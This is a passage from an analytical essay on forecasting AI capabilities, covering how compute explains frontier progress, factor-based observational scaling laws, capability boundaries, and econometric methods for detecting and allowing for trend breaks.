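Some of the evidence doesn't depend on how the capability scale spaces the models. R1 beats DeepSeek-V3 on any scale that keeps the models in order, so that improvement remains even if the change in slope doesn't. METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, the time a task takes, and its growth also sped up. But Epoch AI measured that speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so the finding still depends on a choice of scale.

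The mix of benchmarks has changed too. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, it can't distinguish between them, and harder tests have to replace it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark in Epoch AI's maths index. If newer tests cover more of the subjects developers have trained for, the index will rise faster than general ability.

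The choice of subjects already affects which model ranks first. In September, Lee scored Astra at 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 for software engineering. Astra led overall by 166 to 164, but an index with more software tests could have put Fable first.

Epoch AI reports that refitting the index with older models and sparser data moved no model more than five places in the rankings. This is good evidence that the order is stable, but it doesn't test the gaps between scores. High scores also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

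### Compute still explains most of the frontier

The study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that a new recipe caused the break. It attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. The team fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of y, which rises by 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute. The period term captures progress shared by all developers, the developer term captures a company's own advantage, and the residual covers everything else about a particular model.

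Compute explains only 32% of the variation across all 809 models, but much more among the best ones. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 tenfold increases, between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models in the first and last periods. That growth on its own would raise the log-odds by 2.9, but the actual rise was 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and developer effects added 0.3, but GPT-4.5's log-odds were 1.3 lower relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2's were relative to Meta's.

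This is compatible with a break partly because the study leaves out the models most likely to have caused it. The data end in March 2025, and the team excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because it had no figures for their inference compute. When it added them back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

The study also addresses a different question, since a factor can explain most of the progress without explaining why progress sped up. Suppose compute adds 6 points a year throughout, while better recipes add 1 point a year for two years and 8 points a year after that. Compute accounts for 86% of the rise in the first two years, but for none of the acceleration.

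The 80 to 90% figure also depends on uncertain compute estimates. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, using outside estimates of its size and training data. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its compute would be near 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of their estimate. With the same fitted slope, compute would then explain about three-quarters of the rise in log-odds, whereas their estimate predicts a larger rise than the one observed.

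The team repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the top model in the last period. But it gave DeepSeek-V3 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the estimate from total parameters, rather than the 10^24.5 estimated from active parameters. With the lower figure, compute would account for about 0.5, instead of 1.5, of the 1.8 rise in log-odds implied by the two models' scores. This adjustment is rough, because correcting other mixture-of-experts models could also change the fitted slope. Compute was very likely a major cause of progress at the frontier up to early 2025, but its exact share is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

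### Why the credit is hard to divide

Public data are even less useful for dividing the rest of the credit among better training data, distillation, architecture and reinforcement learning. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, a company's advantage includes its datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning and engineering. Separating these would require a record of what went into each model, which developers rarely publish.

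Even with a fuller record, there might not be a single answer, because the benefit of one change can depend on another. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts is worth 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25. A developer who scales up from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP and switches to mixture of experts increases effective compute 400,000-fold. An analyst could correctly attribute 1.1× to the architecture and about 364,000× to scaling by counting the architecture first, or 4× to the architecture and 100,000× to scaling by counting scaling first.

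Reinforcement learning and pretraining interact similarly, since a stronger base model gains more from the same reinforcement learning. Measuring such effects properly requires training models with and without each change at several scales, which outside researchers can't afford to do at the frontier.

Inside access is of limited help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3× to 3×. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of this acceleration.

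Others interpret the same data differently. nostalgebraist interprets it as the delayed effect of reinforcement learning. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits well with a jump when a larger family of models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The same problem arises with OpenAI's 2026 break in pretraining loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed what was wrong, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had spare compute to use. A sudden break in the record could therefore come from research that had progressed steadily.

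## Forecasting from measured capabilities and upper limits

Forecasters rarely know enough about a training recipe to correct a compute curve for it, so some researchers have looked for methods that need less of this information. One approach predicts from a model's measured capabilities instead of its training compute. Another still uses compute but predicts only the best scores that models reach with a given amount, whatever their recipes.

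### A few factors behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this pattern to build scaling laws without training any models. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models, which have had no post-training. The models came from 21 families, such as Llama 2, which includes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

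They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then a second combination that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first combination, or factor, is close to an overall average and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together explained about 97%. The second factor mainly reflects maths and programming, and the third mainly programming.

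The method has three equations, where S is the list of a model's factors:

- from compute to factors: S = θ_f log C + ν_f
- from factors to the standard benchmarks: B_i = γ_i · S
- from factors to a new task: ln(y/(1 − y)) = β · S + α

B_i is the score on benchmark i, y is the score on the new task, and the dot denotes a weighted sum of the factors. Only the first equation depends on the family, f, because each family has its own starting point and slope for turning compute into capability. So two models with the same factors should get the same score on the new task, whatever their recipes.

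A forecaster can calculate S from published scores without knowing C, so the method also works for models like GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed.

A forecaster can also use the equations to express a model's capability in FLOP, as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it on the task. Suppose that β · S + α is 0 for a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23 FLOP and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. If a model from another family reaches 0.5 with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, it matches a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23.5, or about 3.2 × 10^23, FLOP. The ratio of the two amounts, about 6.3×, is the model's compute-equivalent gain. Because β differs between tasks, the gain does too.

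### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. In most tests they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the other 30.

The first tests used tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump from chance to high accuracy as models grew. These included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and multiplying two-digit numbers. With 77 models instead of the usual handful, the jumps looked like steep but smooth S-shaped curves. The factors predicted where scores would start rising steeply, often from models that did only slightly better than chance, while predictions from training compute were much less accurate.

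The team also predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning on grade-school maths problems. The gain grew quickly with capability. Taking the majority answer from five such attempts helped further, but this added benefit grew more slowly.

For AI agents, which act over many steps, the factors predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from models that scored at least 10 points lower. This evidence is weaker because the team held out only the top tenth of models on each of two benchmarks. When the team held out a fifth of the models on one benchmark, the predictions were somewhat too low.

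In May 2024 the team published its fitted equations as predictions for future models. By September it had tested them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were reasonably accurate and better than those based on compute. The team stopped adding models on 1 September, eleven days before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the test does not show whether the equations work for reasoning models.

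### The link that breaks and the link that usually holds

When a developer changes the recipe, the link from compute to factors breaks first. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from text that other models had written, are a clear example. Ruan and colleagues list these figures for Phi-2 and the smallest Llama 2:

| | Llama 2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
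| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.8% | 57.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77.7% | 74.9% |
| XWinograd (pronouns in several languages) | 75.5% | 52.7% |

A curve from compute to MMLU or HumanEval scores fitted to Llama models would badly underestimate Phi-2. Part of Phi-2's advantage comes from the compute used to generate its training text, which the curve doesn't count. The new recipe also changed the pattern of scores. Phi-2 is far better at programming than the curve would predict, but it scores close to the 50% chance level on the multilingual test. Several factors can represent this difference, which a single overall score would hide.

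This helps only once a model exists and someone has tested it. To predict a model that nobody has trained, a forecaster still needs the link from compute to factors. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduce the problem to testing one smaller model from the same family. In their law, each skill k of a family f depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

skill = α_fk + β_k · (log N, log D, log N × log D)

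The weights β_k are the same for all families, and only the starting level α_fk differs. It includes the effects of data quality, post-training and the rest of the recipe. One small model is enough to estimate α_fk, but this assumes that a new recipe shifts each skill by a constant amount. Mixture of experts and some data filters seem to change the slope as well, so a forecast based on one small model would miss the part of the gain that grows with scale.

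Another option is to predict capability from the calendar. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. Some went directly from compute or release date to the score. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either the first factor or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of answers. The team fitted each method to older models among a set of 38 and tested it on newer ones. The typical errors, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points, were:

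| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First factor | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date did best when combined with a measure of capability, probably because it reflects improvements in recipes as well as growth in compute. But few models set records, and some test periods lasted only two months. A time trend also fails when the pace of progress changes, as it did for the ECI in 2024.

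The team predicted that by January 2026, agents would solve 54% of tasks with a simple set-up and 87% with the best one on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The difference comes from the tools, prompts and extra computation around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved about 33% with the team's simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. So even a perfect measure of a model's capability would leave a lot of uncertainty about what people will get it to do. The team warned that reasoning models might make both forecasts too low.

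### When the factors mislead

More recent data suggest that a few factors still explain most of the variation in scores now that reasoning models are common. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models that had all taken the same tests. The researchers also predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five of the new model's own scores. Half of the predictions were within 4.83 points of the actual score. That is a small error, since running the same test with different software can change a score by more than 5 points.

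This supports the general idea more than any particular set of fitted weights. Zeng and Papailiopoulos refitted their factors as new models came out, so many of the predictions used data that already included reasoning models. Nobody has shown that weights fitted only to models from before September 2024 would have predicted later ones equally well.

The factors can also miss a skill that the original benchmarks don't cover. Ruan and colleagues had this problem with a task that involves converting words to phonetic symbols. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested for it more systematically with 19 reasoning tasks. Kearns held out one task at a time, calculated factors from the other 18, and predicted the highest fifth of scores on the held-out task from the lower scores. The average squared error, on a log-odds scale, was 1.47 with the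 factors and 3.56 with model size alone.

The error varied widely between the tasks in that average. It was 0.09 for answering questions about a table of penguins and 10.09 for working out when someone could have visited a place. For a model whose true score is 50%, a typical error would give a prediction of about 58% or 42% on the first task and about 96% or 4% on the second. A forecaster who cares about one dangerous skill can't assume that it will be as predictable as the average task.

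Kearns also argues that the main factor is largely a proxy for model size, in which case replacing compute with capability would achieve little. But in Kearns's own data, size explains less than half of the variation in the main factor, and size alone predicts much worse than the factors do. Kearns is right that the factor mixes scale with skill, but the method still has an advantage.

Training on the test task or on leaked test questions raises a model's benchmark score and the factors calculated from it, so the forecast for an unrelated task rises even if the model is no better at it. Ruan and colleagues say that their method doesn't account for leaks or for differences in training recipe within a model family.

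A reasoning model's scores depend on how long it may think, so S has no single value. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting scores across a range of thinking budgets. If a forecaster calculates the factors from short answers and the new task allows hours of work, the old weights may not apply. Measuring S at the thinking budget the task allows should help, but published scores often use different budgets for different benchmarks.

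### The best scores at each level of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept compute on the horizontal axis. They asked how well a model can do after good post-training, given its base model's pretraining compute, rather than trying to predict each model's performance. Their data cover about 7,000 models, roughly 2,000 of which they tested themselves.

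A capability boundary, estimated separately for each benchmark, is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute don't exceed. The average score would mix good recipes with careless ones, and the highest score would depend too much on cheating and on how many models people trained. For example, one model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks where the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

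The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score the curve can give, and y₀ + L is the highest. To place the curve near the top of the data, Zhang and colleagues used a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. A model that scores r above the curve adds 0.98r to the penalty, while one that scores r below it adds 0.02r. The total penalty is therefore smallest when about 2% of models lie above the curve. The team used a slightly smoothed version, which is easier to compute.

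### Testing the boundary on later models

The researchers divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the others were the following three quarters, up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next.

The main check was the coverage error, which is the share of models with similar compute that score at or below the predicted boundary, minus the intended 98%. If the next period has 200 such models, four should exceed the boundary. If ten do, coverage is 95% and the coverage error is −3 points. A negative error means that newer models exceed the old boundary more often than intended.

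| Benchmark | Estimated boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Coverage error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | Within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 56.3% | Within 2 points |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Within 2 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Within 2 points |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Newer models exceeded it too often at first |
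| MATH Level 5 (hard competition maths) | 53.9% | Newer models exceeded it too often, more than on IFEval |

An error within 2 points is a less demanding standard than it sounds. The intended coverage is 98% and actual coverage can't be above 100%, so the error can never be more than +2, even if the boundary is far too high. An error of −2 means that twice as many models exceeded the boundary as intended. Across all six tasks, the S-shaped curve missed the intended coverage by an average of 2.2 points in the next period, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

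Zhang and colleagues got a more impressive result from a longer test, which included models released up to March 2026, a year after the last period, some of them from new families such as Qwen3. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard still lay above nearly all of the best new scores, with the main exceptions in maths.

The leaderboard's scoring method may explain part of this stability. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, it compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model can't reason first. Models write out their own answers only on IFEval and MATH Level 5, the two tasks where the boundary moved. Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure for the models they tested themselves. When DeepSeek let a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reason before answering, it scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. That is 20 points above the estimated boundary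 for 10^24 FLOP. The base model used more compute than that, but the extra compute probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The four stable boundaries may therefore be limits on what models can answer without reasoning first.

### Knowledge and reasoning move differently

The largest contrast comes from a second model in the same study, which predicts the boundary from parameter count and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, it gives these estimates for the earliest and latest dates in the data:

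| Benchmark | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The odds of a correct answer rose about 500-fold in maths but only about sixfold on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing scores around 0.10. Correcting for guessing raises the MMLU-Pro increase to about 15-fold, still far less than in maths.

A plausible explanation is that a model has to store facts in its parameters, so a small model runs out of room, whereas post-training can teach it to use what it knows in longer chains of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models fits this explanation. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so post-training has much more to add on those two benchmarks.

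Better recipes don't explain all of the change, because developers also trained small models for much longer. According to the figures collected by Ruan and colleagues, the original Llama 13B was trained on 1 trillion tokens, while the smaller Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion and used nine times as much compute. Models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in training compute. This also explains how the MMLU-Pro boundary could rise so much for 13-billion-parameter models while hardly moving for a given amount of compute, since many of the newer models used more compute and so were further along the curve.

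Model size still matters in maths. In the latest period, adding parameters raises the log-odds of a correct answer more on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. But a small increase in size adds almost three times as many percentage points on MMLU-Pro as on MATH Level 5, because small models already score near the top in maths. A harder maths test might again show a clear advantage for large models.

Leading closed models show a similar split. Among those with known compute, Zhang and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose with pretraining compute, while scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME exam showed no such pattern. Leaked questions could exaggerate progress in maths, so the team checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME exam did better on it than their scores on an older maths test would predict. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance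 (p = 0.15). The check can't rule out modest leaks, and it doesn't cover MATH Level 5, whose questions were public before any of these models existed.

### What the boundary can miss

The horizontal axis measures the compute used to pretrain the base model, but not the compute used for teacher models or reinforcement learning. A developer who plans for only the compute on the axis could therefore end up with a model that scores well below the prediction.

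The sample is also less varied than its size of 7,000 models suggests. Most are open models that people adapted from a few popular base models. Across the four leaderboard periods, 633 models started from Llama 3 8B. At some levels of compute, the boundary mostly describes what people achieved with one or two base models, and a better base model with the same compute could exceed it.

The period tests also compare models only where the two periods overlap in compute. They show whether the boundary stays the same at budgets developers have already used, but not at the larger budgets to which forecasts of the next frontier model must extrapolate.

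Even at familiar compute budgets, the estimated boundary holds only until training recipes change enough to raise it. Zhang and colleagues expect that a new class of recipe or architecture could do this, and that too many models would then exceed the old boundary in the next period. The method can therefore detect such a change only after it happens.

It may also take time to detect that a new recipe has shifted the boundary. Suppose there are 1,000 models with similar compute, of which 20 should exceed the boundary, and 15 more exceed it because they use a new recipe. Coverage falls to 96.5%, an error of −1.5 points, which is within the range that the study treats as stable. The pinball loss would be a stronger sign of the change if the 15 models were far above the curve. But the boundary is designed not to move much in response to isolated high scores, so the first few models with a better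 recipe are hard to distinguish from the first few whose scores were inflated by cheating.

Once enough new models exist, updating the boundary takes fairly little testing. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose the most informative models to test, and recovered nearly the same curves as full testing with about 20% of the effort, or 5% for GPQA and MUSR. For maths and other tasks with checkable answers, forecasters should probably treat the current boundary as a low estimate of what the same pretraining compute will achieve a year later.

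## Statistical forecasting when relationships can break

Forecasters who use measured skills and capability boundaries need less information about training recipes, but a new recipe can still change the relationships their forecasts depend on. Economists have faced this problem for decades, because laws, technologies and habits change while they collect data. Their methods can help forecasters notice a break sooner and make better use of old data, but are much less useful for predicting the next break.

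### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of statistical models to compare government policies. The models of the time forecast the economy well over short periods, and they implied that a country could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting higher inflation. Lucas argued that good short-term forecasts were no evidence for this trade-off, because the fitted relationships depended on what people expected, and a new policy would change their expectations.

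One of his examples uses a theory in which people spend a fixed share of the income they expect in the long run. Suppose the share is 90%, and half of the variation in income is temporary. A statistician will find that an extra dollar of income goes with only about 45 cents of extra spending. If the government then makes a tax cut that everyone knows is permanent, people will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar. The 45-cent estimate depended on the old mix of temporary and lasting income changes, so it is less stable than the 90% share.

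Lucas also noticed that forecasters kept their models accurate by refitting them often, ignoring data from before 1947 and correcting new forecasts for recent errors. If the constants in a model drift, these habits can give good forecasts for the next quarter even though the model is useless over a decade.

The Lucas critique applies only partly to AI. Developers do respond to incentives. OpenAI, for example, put more effort into post-training because post-training offered more improvement per dollar. A forecaster therefore can't assume that developers would use compute the same way if it became scarce. But many recipe changes come from new techniques, and Lucas treated technological change as a separate cause of drift.

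For AI, a more stable relationship would survive a change of training recipe. The best candidates so far are the link from measured skills to other tasks, the link from pretraining loss to test loss, and the capability boundaries for knowledge tests. Each has held only under limited conditions, so forecasters don't yet have one they can trust through every change of recipe.

### How a break looks while it is happening

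Suppose the top capability score rises by 8 points a year, and individual scores scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. A forecaster who knows the trend exactly would give a 95% interval of 3.9 points on either side. The trend then changes to 15 points a year, roughly as Epoch AI's index did in 2024, and the forecaster continues to use the old one:

| Time since the break | Average error of the forecast | Chance that a new score is outside the interval |
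|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 points too low | 6% |
| 3 months | 1.8 points too low | 14% |
| 6 months | 3.5 points too low | 42% |
| 12 months | 7 points too low | 94% |

The new trend line leaves the interval after nearly seven months. A single high score before then could easily be chance, since 5% of scores fall outside the interval even without a break.

A series of errors is more informative than a single error. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, treat growing errors in one direction as the sign of a new trend. With one new score a month, the six errors in this example would together be, on average, about 2.8 standard deviations from what the old trend predicts. But this assumes the forecaster already suspects when the break began.

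Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a forecaster could detect a break in the trend of AI capabilities. They simulated benchmark scores for models whose rate of improvement suddenly doubled, then estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted a line with one bend. With moderate noise, they detected the change within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection much more than the size of the acceleration did.

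The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real break had a 20% chance and the method always detected it, only about 40% of alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. It would have narrowly missed the 2024 break, because it counts only accelerations of at least 2× and the measured one was 1.95×.

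The same study shows that a straight line fitted to the data available at the start of September 2024, with no allowance for a break, would have slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. The small error is only partly reassuring, because the data already included several months of faster progress after the fitted break in April, which made the forecast easier.

### Curves with built-in bends

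A forecaster can also use a formula that allows for breaks. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed this one:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is its initial slope on a logarithmic plot. The product has one factor for each break, where dᵢ is the break's position, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ is the width, so a small fᵢ means a sharp bend. Busbridge and colleagues used a factor of the same form in their distillation law.

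The team fitted the broken law and four simpler formulas to smaller training runs and compared their predictions for larger ones. The broken law gave the best predictions on 69% of the vision tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The next best formula came first on 14% and 10%. Unlike the simpler formulas, the broken law can describe performance that gets worse before it improves.

However, this method needs data from close to the break or beyond it. When the team trained small models to add four-digit numbers, the error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. The team could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, the team needed points at 415 or above.

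In the formula, the sharper a break is, the less it affects the error at scales well below it. Suppose a break increases the slope by 0.2, and the largest run so far is at a tenth of the scale where the break occurs. At that run, a wide break (f = 1) lowers the part of the error above the limit by about 2%, which might be detectable with careful measurement, while a sharp one (f = 0.1) lowers it by about two parts in a trillion. Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

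Breaks caused by new recipes are even harder to forecast, because their position on the compute axis depends on when developers find and adopt the recipe. The break in the addition task depends on the number of examples, so another team using the same recipe should find it in about the same place.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies a similar idea to calendar time, with one curve for base models and another for reasoning. Both curves eventually flatten, so the paper forecasts a plateau in the near future unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Splitting progress into components makes this assumption easy to see, but it doesn't show how likely another breakthrough is. The top score on Epoch AI's index was still rising in November 2026.

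*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for fitting scaling curves give only a single best curve. A Bayesian method gives a range of plausible curves, which describes the uncertainty better, but the range depends on which bends the researchers considered plausible beforehand.

### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that discarding all data from before a break can make forecasts worse. Old data bias the estimate towards the old relationship, but an estimate from only a few new observations is very noisy. Keeping more old data helps when the break is small, when little time has passed since the break, or when the data became noisier at the break.

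In the example with 8 and 15 points a year, suppose a new record score arrives every three months, about as often as in Epoch AI's data. Six months after the break, the forecaster has three scores on the new trend, counting one at the break. A line through those three has a typical slope error of 5.7 points a year, while the old slope is off by 7. Averaging the two slopes reduces the typical error to 4.5. After a year, with five scores, the new slope's typical error falls to 2.5, and averaging it equally with the old slope would increase the error.

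The best weights depend on the size of the break, which the forecaster doesn't know. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared several practical methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations:

- estimate the date of the break and use only later data
- estimate the break's date and size, then calculate how much earlier data to include
- try many starting dates and keep the one that would have given the best recent forecasts
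- average the forecasts from many starting dates, either equally or with weights based on recent accuracy

No method was best in every case. Estimating the date of the break first worked well for large breaks, which are easy to find. For small breaks, it was better to treat the date as unknown, and the equal average did particularly well. Calculating the ideal amount of old data usually did slightly worse than using only data from after the estimated break, because errors in the break's estimated date and size carried over into the calculation.

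AI records are much shorter than these simulated series. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two or three observations for each constant. A straight line has two constants, so it needs four to six observations, which is more than a year of record-setting models. The methods help forecasts recover from the last break, but they assume that no further break occurs during the forecast period.

Forecasters can at least account for uncertainty about when the last break happened. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on judgement about research experiments, finds a break in the trend at GPT-5.2. The study resampled its data 1,000 times and re-estimated the date of the break each time, so its intervals for the current rate of progress include uncertainty about when that rate began.

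### Intervals that widen after misses

Another approach, conformal prediction, leaves the forecasting model unchanged and uses the sizes of past errors to set the width of the interval around its predictions. For a 95% interval, it chooses a width that would have covered about 95% of those errors. This works if future errors are similar to past ones, which they are not after a break.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a correction after every forecast:

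αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target miss rate α is 5% for a 95% interval, and αₜ is the rate used to set the current width. The term errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ controls the size of the correction. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly. With a 5% target, 19 hits offset one miss.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a target of 90%. Ordinary intervals missed too often for long periods on some shares, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals stayed close to the target for all 12 shares in the test.

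They also proved a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the data change. After T forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. The value of γ in the share price test was 0.005. With that value and a 5% target, the bound is 191/T, so guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target takes about 3,800 forecasts. At four record-setting models a year, that would take more than 900 years. The bound covers the worst case, and the method may do much better in practice, but the guarantee is no use for a record this short.

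A larger γ doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes 210 forecasts, or about 50 years. A single miss would also push αₜ from 5% to below zero, where the method's intervals include every possible score. The next nine forecasts, covering more than two years, would therefore be useless.

Even with plenty of data, the interval widens only after the forecasts have started to miss. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole data stream. An interval could miss repeatedly just after a break and still meet the guarantee if it then covered the outcomes for years. The method is better suited to capability boundaries, which are estimated from thousands of models, though a new recipe that many developers adopt at once would still cause a run of misses.

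### Simulating the next break

The remaining tool allows for breaks before they happen. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, assume that the relationships in different periods vary around a common average, so past breaks contain information about future ones. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate when past breaks occurred, how long each period lasted, and how much the relationship varied between periods.
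2. Simulate many possible futures. In each, draw at random whether and when new breaks occur, and draw the new relationship from the range estimated in step 1.
3. Combine the simulated outcomes into one forecast and interval, allowing for uncertainty about the number of past breaks.

On interest rates for US government debt, this gave better forecasts than methods that ignored breaks, especially over long periods.

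The effect on an interval can be large. Return to the trend of 8 points a year, and suppose there is some chance that it changes to 15 during the coming year, with every date equally likely. The 95% interval for the score in a year's time, relative to the old trend, becomes:

| Chance of a break during the year | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.9 | +3.9 |
| 10% | −3.8 | +5.7 |
| 20% | −3.7 | +6.9 |
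| 30% | −3.6 | +7.5 |

Only the upper end moves much, because the example allows only for faster progress. If the 20% chance of a break were split equally between progress speeding up and slowing down by 7 points a year, the interval would extend about 5.7 points on either side of the old trend. The length of the forecast matters even more. With a 20% chance each year of the change to 15 points a year, and at most one break, the upper end after two years is about 14 points above the old trend.

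These results depend on the assumed chance and size of a break, and the AI record contains little information about either. Epoch AI's original analysis found one break in four years. The standard 95% interval for counts of rare events then puts the yearly chance of a break anywhere from under 1% to about 75%. A Bayesian forecaster who began by treating every yearly chance as equally likely would now estimate 33%. One who began with the equivalent of ten years of data containing one break would estimate 14%.

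The size of a break is even less certain. Progress ran at 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. If rates of progress follow a bell curve, a standard 95% prediction interval for a third rate, based only on those two, runs from −67 to +91 points a year. Any narrower range must come mainly from the forecaster's prior assumptions. Doubling the assumed size of the break in the table, for example, would raise the upper end at 20% from 6.9 to about 12.5.

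Forecasters could look to other technologies for more examples. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) analyzes 1.74 million records of electronic components. Across 29 capabilities, such as memory speed, 78% of large advances took place within a single year. In three-year periods that began with a large advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement on average, though part of that share comes from choosing periods with a strong first year. The data also cover sudden jumps in commercial products, while the 2024 break in AI seems to have been mainly a change in pace. The study is therefore a reason to include jumps in a simulation, but a poor guide to how large or frequent jumps would be in AI.

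### What data from before a break can't show

The main limit of all four tools is that they can't predict the date or size of a sharp break from data collected before it, and there are too few past breaks to estimate either well. Better statistical methods can't fix this, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

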